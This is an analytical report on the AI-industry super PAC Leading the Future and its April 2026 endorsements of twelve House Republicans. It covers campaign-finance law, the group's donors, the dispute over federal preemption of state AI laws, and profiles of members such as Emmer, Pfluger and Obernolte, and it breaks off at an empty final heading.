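# Leading the Future's April 2026 endorsements of House Republican incumbents

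## Leading the Future and the dispute over a national AI law

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees funded by investors and executives in the AI industry. It started in August 2025 to prepare for the November 2026 congressional elections, and it wants Congress to replace differing state AI rules with a single national set. On 16 April 2026, it endorsed twelve House Republican incumbents. How much can be inferred from these endorsements depends on what such a committee can legally do for a candidate and on what Congress had done about AI by that spring.

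### What a super PAC can do for a candidate

The committee at the head of the network is a super PAC, a type of political action committee that dates from 2010. In January of that year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions could spend without limit on elections. A federal appeals court then ruled in *SpeechNow v. FEC* that the government could not cap contributions to groups that only spend independently of candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* explains that the government may cap political contributions to prevent corruption, but the court reasoned that independent spending does not corrupt candidates. Many critics dispute that premise, but the law rests on it.

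A super PAC may therefore accept any amount from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, though not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. But a donor may have received the money from someone else, and the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that the original source does not always become public.

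None of this money may go to a candidate, because super PACs may not contribute to candidates. The Federal Election Commission's training guide *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 2* (2026) lists the limits for ordinary PACs as $5,000 per candidate per election for those that qualify as "multicandidate" committees and $3,500 for the rest. A super PAC may not even pay for the room or coffee at a candidate's fundraising breakfast, since these costs count as in-kind contributions.

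A super PAC can make unlimited independent expenditures. These pay for messages that expressly urge people to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate, and the spender must not arrange them with the candidate, the campaign or a party. If the spender does act "in cooperation, consultation or concert" with the campaign, the spending becomes an in-kind contribution, which a super PAC cannot legally make. The Federal Election Commission's *Understanding independent expenditures* states that the candidate's campaign does not have to report independent expenditures, so anyone looking for them has to search the spender's filings.

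An endorsement does not commit a super PAC to spending money. A super PAC can endorse a member of Congress without buying any advertisements for that member, and it can spend heavily on someone it has never endorsed. Leading the Future's April 2026 endorsements show that it wanted to be publicly associated with twelve particular Republicans. FEC filings would show whether it also spent money on them.

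### Donors, funds and arms

SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported the launch on 25 August 2025. In its launch release, which the business site Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group said it had more than $100 million in initial funding "already committed". Its named supporters were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale; and the AI search company Perplexity. The group promised independent expenditures in primaries and general elections to support candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who do not.

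FEC reports list the contributions a super PAC has received, so they exclude money that donors have only committed. Leading the Future (2026) reported $50.1 million in contributions from 15 August to 31 December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the group attributed equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, and Perplexity gave $100,000. For January to March 2026, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists a single contribution, another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, again split between the two founders. By the end of March the super PAC had received $75.1 million, all of it attributed to four people except Perplexity's $100,000. Neither report lists OpenAI as a donor.

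The group filed the second report on 15 April, the day before it published its list, so the report gives a good picture of the group's finances when it made the endorsements. Leading the Future began the year with $39.3 million and ended March with $51.1 million. In between, it sent $5 million each to the super PACs American Mission and Think Big, and $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee. It reported about $350,000 in running costs, mostly for consultants, and no independent expenditures.

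That zero appears because Leading the Future spends on federal races through its two arms, American Mission in Republican contests and Think Big in Democratic ones. Searching the FEC's records for Leading the Future alone will turn up no advertising for anybody, which could wrongly suggest that the group stayed out of the elections. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which lets an advocacy organisation keep its donors private. Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project tracking the industry's political money, objects that this layering obscures where the funds came from.

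Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) relayed a larger figure, the group's announcement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, nearly twice what the super PAC had reported. Only a small amount of outside money went directly to the affiliates in the 2025 filings, where NOTUS found $500,000 from Conway to Think Big and $250,000 from Lonsdale's company to American Mission. Fox News reported that the network had more than $70 million in the bank at the start of the year, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) added up the FEC filings of the super PAC and its affiliates and got $49.6 million. The nonprofit, the state committees and unpaid pledges may explain the difference, but federal filings cannot confirm this. The $51.1 million is the safer figure for federal elections.

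Two strategists, Republican Zac Moffatt and Democrat Josh Vlasto, run the group. Moffatt founded and heads the consulting firm Targeted Victory and was digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. According to the group's launch release, the firm's past and present clients include more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*.

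Leading the Future took its design from Fairshake, which counted Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors, and hoped to repeat its success. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as gathering a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending on allies, or possible allies, in both parties. In the 2024 elections Fairshake spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost the Senate primary in California, and helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of crypto. A few expensive fights show other politicians what the fund can do, and a large unspent balance then serves as a promise to allies and a warning to opponents. An endorsement therefore matters even without spending behind it, though its effect is very hard to measure. Campaign Legal Center's *The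 AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the arrangement as a way for a handful of donors to drown out the public. Moffatt and Vlasto presented their network at its launch as a "counterforce" to people who want to slow AI down. By April 2026 it had a rival in Public First, a network that favours stronger rules, has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, and likewise has an arm for each party.

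### Preemption, and the law that Alex Bores co-wrote

Leading the Future has fought no politician harder than Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York state legislature who ran for Congress in 2026. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), which illustrates what the dispute is about. The Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state.

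American states can pass such laws because Congress has not stopped them. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Both are forms of preemption. If Congress preempted state rules on the development of AI models, New York could no longer enforce the duties in the RAISE Act. Whether developers would still owe similar duties would depend on whether the same federal law set national safety rules, since Congress could preempt the state rules without replacing them.

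### Attempts in Washington up to April 2026

The House of Representatives' 2025 draft of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package, contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported the moratorium. Bloomberg Government reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) that Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios did too. House members voted on the moratorium only as one clause of a much larger bill, so a Republican's vote for the bill is weak evidence of that member's view of AI law.

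The Senate's version was milder in form. A state that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million federal fund (Insurance Journal, 2025). Some Republicans still objected because they thought their own states had good AI laws, and others because they disliked putting popular internet grants at risk (Axios, 2025). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee and sponsored the provision, agreed on a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn then dropped the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in submitting an amendment to remove the whole provision ("Strike section 40012").

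The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), which reproduces the congressional record, lists the vote as record vote number 363. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, joined the 99 to 1 vote to strike it, MeriTalk reported. The count shows that the provision was already lost when senators voted and that all but one saw no use in defending it. It does not prove that almost nobody in the Senate wanted preemption, though people often cite it that way. The Senate then passed the bill without the moratorium by 51 to 50, the House accepted it on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy. Leading the Future launched about eight weeks later. The timing, and the overlap between its donors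 and the moratorium's supporters, suggest that the defeat was a factor, though the group gave a broader purpose in its launch release.

Later in 2025, supporters of preemption tried and failed to get it into the annual defence bill, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). The administration kept pursuing it, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on a national AI policy. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order. According to AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation*, the order instead gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and assigned a new AI Litigation Task Force under the Attorney General to challenge state laws in court. Trump also told two advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, according to the law firm Steptoe's account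 of the order.

That proposal appeared on 20 March 2026 as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It has four pages and 27 recommendations, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The central recommendation is that Congress "should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard. Others concern children, creators' rights and free speech. The White House also wants national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand what the most advanced models can do. It would rely on existing agencies for oversight.

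Two days earlier Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, had published a draft of a federal AI law. The law firm Alston & Bird judged it broadly in line with the White House's priorities, with notable differences on copyright and the liability of AI developers. Blackburn thus seems to have objected in 2025 more to the terms of preemption than to the principle. Both texts were only proposals. When Leading the Future published its list on 16 April, Congress had not preempted state AI laws or enacted the "national framework" that the group asks candidates to support.

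### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company offers the same AI model in every state, so it must either satisfy all of their laws at once or follow the strictest of them everywhere. In the second case, they say, the legislature of one large state in effect decides for people who never elected it. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposed. The White House fears that this patchwork will raise compliance costs, disturb trade between states and slow innovation, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Supporters also argue that delay would hurt the United States abroad. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* ties a national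 standard to competition with China, as do Moffatt and Vlasto.

Defenders of state rules argue that Congress had no law to replace the states' laws, so a moratorium would have removed existing protections in exchange for a promise. They add that ten years is a very long time for a technology that changes every few months. Cantwell says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that states can act against robocalls and deepfakes and make safety rules for driverless cars. Opposition to the moratorium was not limited to Democrats. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget in Major Blow* lists 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers among the opponents, in a coalition that crossed ideological lines. Defenders also argue that state officials are closer to the people who complain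 to them, and that other states can decline to copy a bad rule.

A uniform national law can still be strict, and states can pass laws that don't contradict one another, so the two sides disagree mainly over how much protection Congress must enact before, or when, it takes power away from the states. Cantwell celebrated the defeat of the moratorium but also looked forward to a new federal framework. Moffatt and Vlasto told reporters at the launch that they wanted "sensible guardrails" and not deregulation, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. A politician who supports "a national framework" may therefore want a strong federal law or little more than an end to state laws.

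## What was announced on 16 April 2026 and how to read the statement

Breitbart News, a right-wing American news site, published Leading the Future's list of twelve House Republican incumbents as an exclusive on 16 April 2026. The group called them its "First Round of House GOP Champions", and Zac Moffatt, the Republican of its two strategists, provided an accompanying statement.

| Member | State | District |
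|---|---|---|
| Tom Emmer | Minnesota | 6th |
| Russell Fry | South Carolina | 7th |
| Brandon Gill | Texas | 26th |
| Mike Haridopolos | Florida | 8th |
| Brian Jack | Georgia | 3rd |
| John Joyce | Pennsylvania | 13th |
| Rich McCormick | Georgia | 7th |
| Riley Moore | West Virginia | 2nd |
| Jay Obernolte | California | 23rd |
| August Pfluger | Texas | 11th |
| Guy Reschenthaler | Pennsylvania | 14th |
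| Rudy Yakym | Indiana | 2nd |

Breitbart's article is the only known source for the list and for Moffatt's words. A search found no release, website page or social media post in which Leading the Future announced the twelve names, and no public reply from any of the members. Posts are easy to miss, so their apparent absence is weak evidence, and it does not show whether the members knew about the endorsement beforehand or wanted it. Axios covered the group's finances on the same day and quoted a separate statement from Moffatt and his Democratic counterpart, Josh Vlasto, but did not mention the list.

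An exclusive like this is good evidence that the group made the endorsements and of how it wanted people to see them. It is much weaker evidence about the members, because the group supplied the description of them.

### What the group left out

Leading the Future did not say whether it would spend money on the twelve incumbents, or how much, though it may have had plans it did not announce. Ten days earlier, by contrast, it had told Fox News that it would put $1.5 million behind Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, three Republicans running for open seats. The money was to pay for broadcast, cable and digital advertising, as well as direct mail.

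The group also did not explain how it chose the members, beyond saying that they had "engaged with the industry" and with the group itself. It did not say what any individual member had done, and "engaged" could cover sponsoring a bill, touring a data centre or taking one meeting with a lobbyist. Engagement also does not necessarily mean support, since a member can meet an industry regularly and still vote against it.

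Moffatt and Vlasto came closer to stating a criterion when they told Axios they would judge candidates on "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI". This explains why a Republican might qualify, but hardly why these twelve did, since many more House Republicans could presumably have met the same test. When the White House published its framework on 20 March, House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that key Republican leaders in Congress were united behind it. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, reported that the House leadership had pledged to turn it into law.

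Another pro-AI group, Innovation Council Action, planned to be more explicit. The nonprofit, backed by White House adviser David Sacks, intended to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores in deciding whom to support or oppose, according to Axios. A scorecard can be crude, but if the group publishes it, outsiders can compare a member's marks with the member's votes. Leading the Future did not release anything similar with its list.

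### Moffatt's statement, claim by claim

Moffatt linked the endorsements to American leadership in AI, credited the Trump administration and described a role for the members in passing a national framework. The statement also mentioned basic safety standards and the protection of children and families. Some of these claims bind the group much more than others.

The goal of American leadership commits the group to almost nothing, because no candidate for Congress campaigns against it. Moffatt did not say whether leadership means the best models, the most chips, the largest sales or the strongest military uses, or which policies would secure it. But Axios reported on the same day that the group's leaders present rapid development and light regulation as crucial to the race with China and to economic security. A reader can accept the goal and still reject that route to it, for instance because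 they think a serious accident would set American companies back further than a safety law would.

Crediting the Trump administration is a political commitment that associates the group with the president's AI policy. The statement came four weeks after the White House published its framework, so the credit probably refers to that document. But the group may not agree with all of the framework's recommendations, and Moffatt did not say which ones it supports. An industry group might not welcome some of them. For example, the White House wants Congress to ensure that new data centres do not raise household electricity bills, and would let states decide through zoning where AI infrastructure goes.

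The most substantial claim is about the members' role in passing a national framework, because it concerns votes. The claim commits the group to seeking a federal law, unlike those who would prefer Congress to do nothing. But Moffatt named no bill and reported no member's promise to vote for one. The White House plan was still only a "legislative vision", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026).

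In May, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) described the group as looking for allies in the next Congress, which would begin in January 2027. By July, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) judged that AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year, because Congress had few working days left. Most of the twelve would therefore probably have to win re-election to perform the role that Moffatt gave them.

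In referring to "basic safety standards", the group publicly accepted that a federal law should contain some safety rules. This is a real concession, since a law that only preempted state rules would contain none. But "basic" is vague, and Moffatt did not say what the standards would require, whether they would be binding, or whether a regulator could fine companies for breaking them. They might, for example, require a company to keep a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, or to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

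The White House framework does not settle it either. It would not require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish safety plans or report accidents. The administration tells Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, and favours "industry-led standards". It recommends that national security agencies plan for potential concerns about the most advanced models and consult their developers.

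Leading the Future's position on New York's RAISE Act gives a better clue to what the group means by "basic". Vlasto told CNBC in July that the group supports the final version of the act. Before it became law, Governor Kathy Hochul had pressed legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to a law in California. CNBC reported that the group still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, in large part because he had pushed for a more aggressive version. The group apparently accepts some duties to publish and report, but will fight hard over how strict they are. This is an inference from a later remark about a state law, and Moffatt's April statement does not commit the group to anything as specific.

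The White House framework is most detailed on protecting children and families, so Moffatt's phrase could refer to concrete measures. The administration wants Congress to require steps to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm on services that minors are likely to use. It also wants age checks, which could be as simple as a parent's confirmation, and parental controls over privacy, screen time and content. But it warns Congress against "open-ended liability", and following that advice could limit what a family can recover in court after a child is harmed. It would let states keep enforcing child protection laws that apply to everyone, including bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material, but a state law written specifically for AI companions might not qualify. Moffatt took no position on liability, age checks or whether such state laws should survive.

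This part of the statement also does little to distinguish Leading the Future from its opponents. CNBC found that the group and its rival, Public First, agree on the need to protect children online. The passage does address a criticism from that week. Axios reported that on 15 April advocacy organisations urged a group of Democrats to reject Leading the Future's support and listed harms to children among the public's worries about AI.

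### State laws and preemption

Moffatt did not mention state laws or preemption, the most disputed part of any national framework. Someone who knew the phrase "national framework" only from the Breitbart article could take it to mean that Congress should write some national rules, and would not learn that states might lose their own rules.

In Washington the phrase already meant more than that. The White House's recommendations include the sentence "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The administration also wants to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. Steve Scalise, the House Majority Leader, later told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Moffatt credited the administration and spoke of passing a framework, so it is reasonable to read the statement as including preemption.

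Moffatt may have omitted the point because it seemed too obvious to state, or because preemption divides Republicans, as the defeat of the 2025 moratorium had shown, while almost everybody can support a framework. The second explanation fits the group's other behaviour somewhat better. In the 6 April article about the three open seats, Fox News itself wrote of a "patchwork of state AI regulations", while Moffatt spoke only of "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". In July, Vlasto even denied that the group was against state laws and cited its support for the RAISE Act as proof. This position is hard to reconcile with the White House plan to preempt such laws.

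The vagueness also lets the group apply one phrase to politicians who want different laws. On 8 May it endorsed the Democrats Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), all three have said that AI needs regulation, for reasons including privacy, security, jobs and the environment.

### How the message changed between April and May

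Moffatt's statement of 6 April contained less policy. It praised "pro-innovation candidates" who would help deliver "a stronger, more prosperous future", and the part that Fox News quoted contained nothing about safety, children or the Trump administration. Moffatt said those candidates understood the need for a framework, whereas the incumbents were to have a role in passing one. The statements differ on this because the twelve incumbents could already vote for a law, which Kingston, Flint and McGowan could only promise to do.

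When the group endorsed ten more House Republicans on 22 May, Moffatt's statement mentioned jobs and China, which the April statement to Breitbart had not. The group had used both arguments before May. In a statement to Axios on 16 April, Moffatt and Vlasto called for a framework that "creates American jobs". American Mission, the group's Republican arm, had brought up China in an advertisement it ran for Chris Gober before the Texas primary in March. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" and said that Gober's support for technology investment in Texas would help to "defeat China". The advertisement did not explicitly mention artificial intelligence.

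The group seems to have chosen from a set of arguments to suit each occasion. News outlets also choose which sentences to print, so a theme missing from a quotation may have been in the full statement. Only the national framework appears throughout, so it is the best guide to what the group wants.

### Why Breitbart may have got the story

Leading the Future does not appear to have explained why it gave the list to Breitbart, so its motive has to be inferred. Most likely, it wanted to reassure Trump's supporters, and perhaps the White House, that it was on their side. According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House was displeased with the AI industry's donations to the group. The article also noted that the group backs Democrats as well as Republicans and that Vlasto has worked for Democrats. Meanwhile, Innovation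 Council Action, backed by Sacks, was presenting itself as the champion of Trump's own AI agenda. Publishing an all-Republican list, with thanks to the administration, in an outlet that Trump's supporters read would help with all of these problems.

The group's other announcements only partly support this reading. It gave the April story about the three open seats to Fox News, which also has a conservative audience, and the three Democratic endorsements to Axios, which covers Washington for readers of both parties. But on 23 April, a week after the Breitbart article, it announced its first endorsements in state legislative races, all of them for Republicans, and shared its plans first with The Hill, a Washington outlet with no comparable conservative identity (*Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative*, 2026). So the group did not always give its Republican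 endorsements to conservative outlets. Breitbart may have asked for the story, or promised it more prominence than others would, and the choice of outlet is at most a minor clue to why the group picked these twelve members.

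## How to weigh the twelve names by office and AI record

Calling politicians champions of a cause implies that they have already fought for it. At least one of the twelve had, since Jay Obernolte of California, who used to run a video game company, had been one of the House's leading voices on AI for two years. Others on the list held powerful offices but had hardly any public record on AI. Office and record are different strengths, because a party leader can decide a bill's fate without having written one, and the House can ignore a specialist's good bills.

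Records are harder to judge than offices because nearly every Republican did some of the things that look like support for the AI industry. All twelve voted in May 2025 for the House bill that contained the moratorium, but only two House Republicans voted against it. In March 2026 a House bill proposed to repeal President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards*, from the American Institute of Physics, lists 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans, so staying off the bill does not distinguish any of the twelve from other Republicans.

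We learn more from things a member did that most colleagues did not, such as sponsoring an AI bill or arguing in public that states should lose their AI laws. The content of the bill matters too, since a member can care a great deal about terrorists using AI and have no view on preemption. We also can't infer from party alone what kind of national framework a member wants. A week after the White House published its proposal, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) described Republican members of Congress expressing different opinions about how AI affects voters and children. Readers can check a particular member in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, which lists the sponsor, cosponsors and committee of federal AI bills.

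### How a bill to override state AI laws gets through the House

The Speaker sends each new bill to the committee that covers its subject. A bill to override state AI laws would go first to Energy and Commerce, whose subjects include interstate commerce and consumer protection. The committee can hold hearings on a bill, rewrite it, or let it die by never voting on it. Its Republicans wrote the 2025 moratorium into the House's bill. Fry, Joyce, Obernolte and Pfluger all sat on the committee. But its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, has the most say over which bills it takes up, and he was not one of the twelve.

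Other committees also handle parts of AI policy. Judiciary covers copyright and much of liability law, while Science covers federal research and the agency that develops technical standards for AI. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), from the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes almost every committee as holding hearings and introducing legislation on AI. By that measure nearly every House member sits on a committee that handles AI, so a seat on Energy and Commerce is a more useful test. But party leaders can bypass even that committee by attaching a provision to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

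Once a major bill leaves committee, the Rules Committee usually sets the length of debate and decides which amendments members may offer. The majority whip then has to find the votes to pass it. The whip's team asks members how they intend to vote, keeps a running count and tries to persuade opponents. If the count falls short, the leaders can delay the vote, amend the bill or drop it. Outsiders seldom see the count, so a whip can influence a bill without leaving much of a public record.

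In late 2023, Tom Emmer and the chief deputy whip, Guy Reschenthaler, told the Ripon Society, a Republican policy organisation, that they did not try to win Democratic votes (*Emmer & Reschenthaler Talk About Republican Whip Operation*). Reschenthaler said they wanted "218 Republican votes on every bill, every time", which is a majority of the House's 435 seats. The House could then send the Senate a conservative bill and bargain from there. Emmer added that whips no longer have the tools they had twenty years ago, because members can use round-the-clock news channels to build their own following, so he tried to show members how a vote would serve them and their voters.

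An AI bill would be a hard test of this approach. With a narrow majority, the leaders can lose only a few Republicans on a party-line vote, and some Republicans like the AI laws their own states have passed. A bill written with Democrats could survive more Republican defections, but it would have to contain more regulation than many Republicans want. Either way, Emmer would tell the leadership how many Republicans would vote for the bill.

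The Republican Study Committee, despite its name, is a caucus, a voluntary group of members with no formal power over bills. It develops conservative policy and tries to persuade the party to adopt it. The Republican Study Committee's *Press Releases* (2026) date its founding to 1973 and give it 190 members, more than any other caucus in Congress. More than four in five House Republicans belong, so its chairman can reach almost the whole party. But a group that large includes people on both sides of any Republican dispute, so its chairman cannot promise its votes on preemption.

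### Tom Emmer

Emmer was the most powerful of the twelve. *House Republican Conference*, dated 16 April 2026, lists only Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise above him. He also had a longer record on technology than most members, although his work was on cryptocurrency. In July 2025, the House passed his Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act, which would stop the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital dollar. He also proposed the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which would exempt software developers from licensing as money transmitters if they never control their customers' money.

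The second bill has something in common with what the AI industry wants. Emmer argued, in effect, that the law should not hold software developers responsible for what others do with their software, and the White House applies similar reasoning to AI developers in its framework. Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor to Leading the Future, also invests heavily in crypto and would have known Emmer as an ally. But this analogy does not show how Emmer would vote on a particular AI law. Someone who opposes a digital dollar because they distrust the federal government could, for the same reason, dislike a federal law that overrides the states.

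The crypto bills also show that a whip's power is limited. On 15 July 2025 a group of Republicans defeated the procedural motion that would have opened debate on three of them, even though Trump and the party's leaders wanted them passed. The House approved all three two days later. If AI preemption reached the floor, Emmer would probably face a similar revolt, perhaps a larger one.

Before April 2026 Emmer had no prominent AI bill of his own, so he is on the list mainly as someone who could help pass a framework. "Champion" describes what the group hoped he would do. His influence outlasted the Congress in which the group endorsed him, since Republicans elected him whip again for the Congress starting in January 2027, according to the House Majority Whip's website.

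### August Pfluger

Pfluger, of Texas, had a platform as chair of the Republican Study Committee and relevant seats on the Energy and Commerce and Homeland Security committees. In February 2025 he introduced the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist groups use generative AI. Having his own AI bill gives him a better claim to the title than Emmer in that respect. But the bill puts no duties on AI companies and leaves state laws unchanged, so it could appeal equally to someone who wants strict rules for AI and someone who wants none.

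His chairmanship was also about to end. Bloomberg Government's *VA Hardliner to Lead Republican Study Committee Next Year* (2026) reported in January that Pfluger could serve only one term and that Ben Cline of Virginia had already secured enough support to succeed him in 2027. Leading the Future could have known this three months before it published its list. Pfluger's chairmanship was a good reason to court him if the group expected Congress to pass a framework in 2026, but his seat on Energy and Commerce mattered more if it was preparing for the next Congress.

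Pfluger also endorsed Obernolte to chair the House Republican Policy Committee in the week of the announcement. This suggests that he was comfortable giving the party's best-known AI specialist a larger role, but it is only slight evidence of his own views on AI, since he may have had other reasons for the endorsement.

### Russell Fry and Brandon Gill

Fry, of South Carolina, was the only one of the twelve on both Energy and Commerce and Judiciary. An AI bill that preempted state rules and limited developers' liability could need both committees' approval, so Fry would have two chances to change it. In February 2025, Energy and Commerce put him on a working group of nine Republicans that was preparing a federal data privacy law. Joyce led the group, which included Obernolte. The group asked the public how such a law should deal with existing state privacy laws and state AI rules, including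 those on automated decisions.

This was close to the dispute over preemption and gave Fry some practice with the issue. Companies had complained about differing state privacy laws for years before they made the same complaint about AI. But asking a question didn't commit Fry to a position. Before April 2026, he had no AI bill comparable to Obernolte's work and no well-known public position on state AI laws. His committee seats are the stronger reason to think he matters.

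Gill, of Texas, sat on Judiciary, Oversight and Budget. Judiciary gave him some influence over liability and copyright, but as a first-term member he had little seniority there. His standing came from founding a conservative news site, DC Enquirer, and from his election as president of the new Republican members' class, both reported in the Washington Examiner's *Capitol's new crop* (2024). He told the newspaper that he and his friends were "looking to execute on the Trump agenda". The priorities in the article were Trump's programme, particularly border security, and did not include AI.

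A member who defines the job this way will probably support an AI framework that Trump endorses. That could help Leading the Future considerably, since members with strong conservative credentials can reassure others who suspect that preemption is a favour to Silicon Valley. But the support would depend on Trump. If the president changed his mind about AI, Gill would have no prominent AI bill or statement on state AI laws tying him to the old position. Of the four best-known names, his record least explains the word "champion".

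### Jay Obernolte

Obernolte had the clearest claim to the description. He studied computer science and founded the game developer FarSight Studios in 1988. In February 2024 Johnson made him co-chair of the House's bipartisan AI task force, alongside the California Democrat Ted Lieu. The task force's report, finished that December, gave weight to advanced AI for national security and to teaching about AI in schools, and treated preemption of state laws as a possibility to study. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a group that tracks corporate influence on government, points out that OpenAI, IBM and Scale AI praised the report.

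He took a firmer position in May 2025, while the moratorium was before the House. At a hearing of an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, Obernolte argued that state rules would stop start-ups that might become the next OpenAI or Google. On this view, a large company can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, but a start-up cannot. Amba Kak, the president of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, disputed the premise, calling the state laws "the bare minimum" and citing rules against revenge porn and rules on insurers' use of AI. Whether Obernolte was right depends largely on the law in question, since a ban on revenge porn costs an honest start-up almost nothing, while a duty to audit every model might cost it a lot.

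By early 2026 he was also stressing that Congress had to put a federal framework into law. In an interview quoted in *The Hill Republican who could get deal* (2026), he said that blocking state rules without one would amount to having no regulation, and that he did not blame people for being uncomfortable with that. His position is very close to Leading the Future's stated one, but he was more candid about the objection than Moffatt was in his statement. In December 2025, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Press Releases* (2026), he took part in an AI policy discussion hosted by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In March, Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported, he proposed a bipartisan bill to study the problems facing small AI businesses, such as access to funding and talent, and uncertainty about regulation.

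For a long time his expertise brought him little power. Four senior tech industry representatives, speaking anonymously, claimed in February that Republican leaders had stifled his influence and that he had been largely absent from high-level talks on AI. They wanted a deal and had reason to embarrass the leaders into making one, so they may have exaggerated. Still, their account is a reason not to assume that the House's AI expert decides its AI policy.

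On 15 April, the day before Leading the Future published its list, House Republicans elected Obernolte chairman of their Policy Committee, which advises the party on its legislative priorities. He won by voice vote after his only opponent, Claudia Tenney of New York, withdrew, according to McCarthy and Hill (2026) in *House Republicans tap Obernolte for policy role*. The Revolving Door Project calls the committee's chairman the fourth-ranking House Republican, but this is too high, since Johnson, Scalise, Emmer and Lisa McClain, who chairs the Republican conference, all rank above him. Obernolte was to hold the post only for the remainder of the Congress, until January 2027, according to a statement from his predecessor, Kevin Hern, reproduced by Capitol Releases.

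Leading the Future could hardly have planned its whole list around a vote held the previous day, and Obernolte would have been an obvious choice even without that vote. He already sat on Energy and Commerce and chaired the Science subcommittee on research and technology. In June he published a draft federal AI law with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026).

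### Guy Reschenthaler and the remaining six

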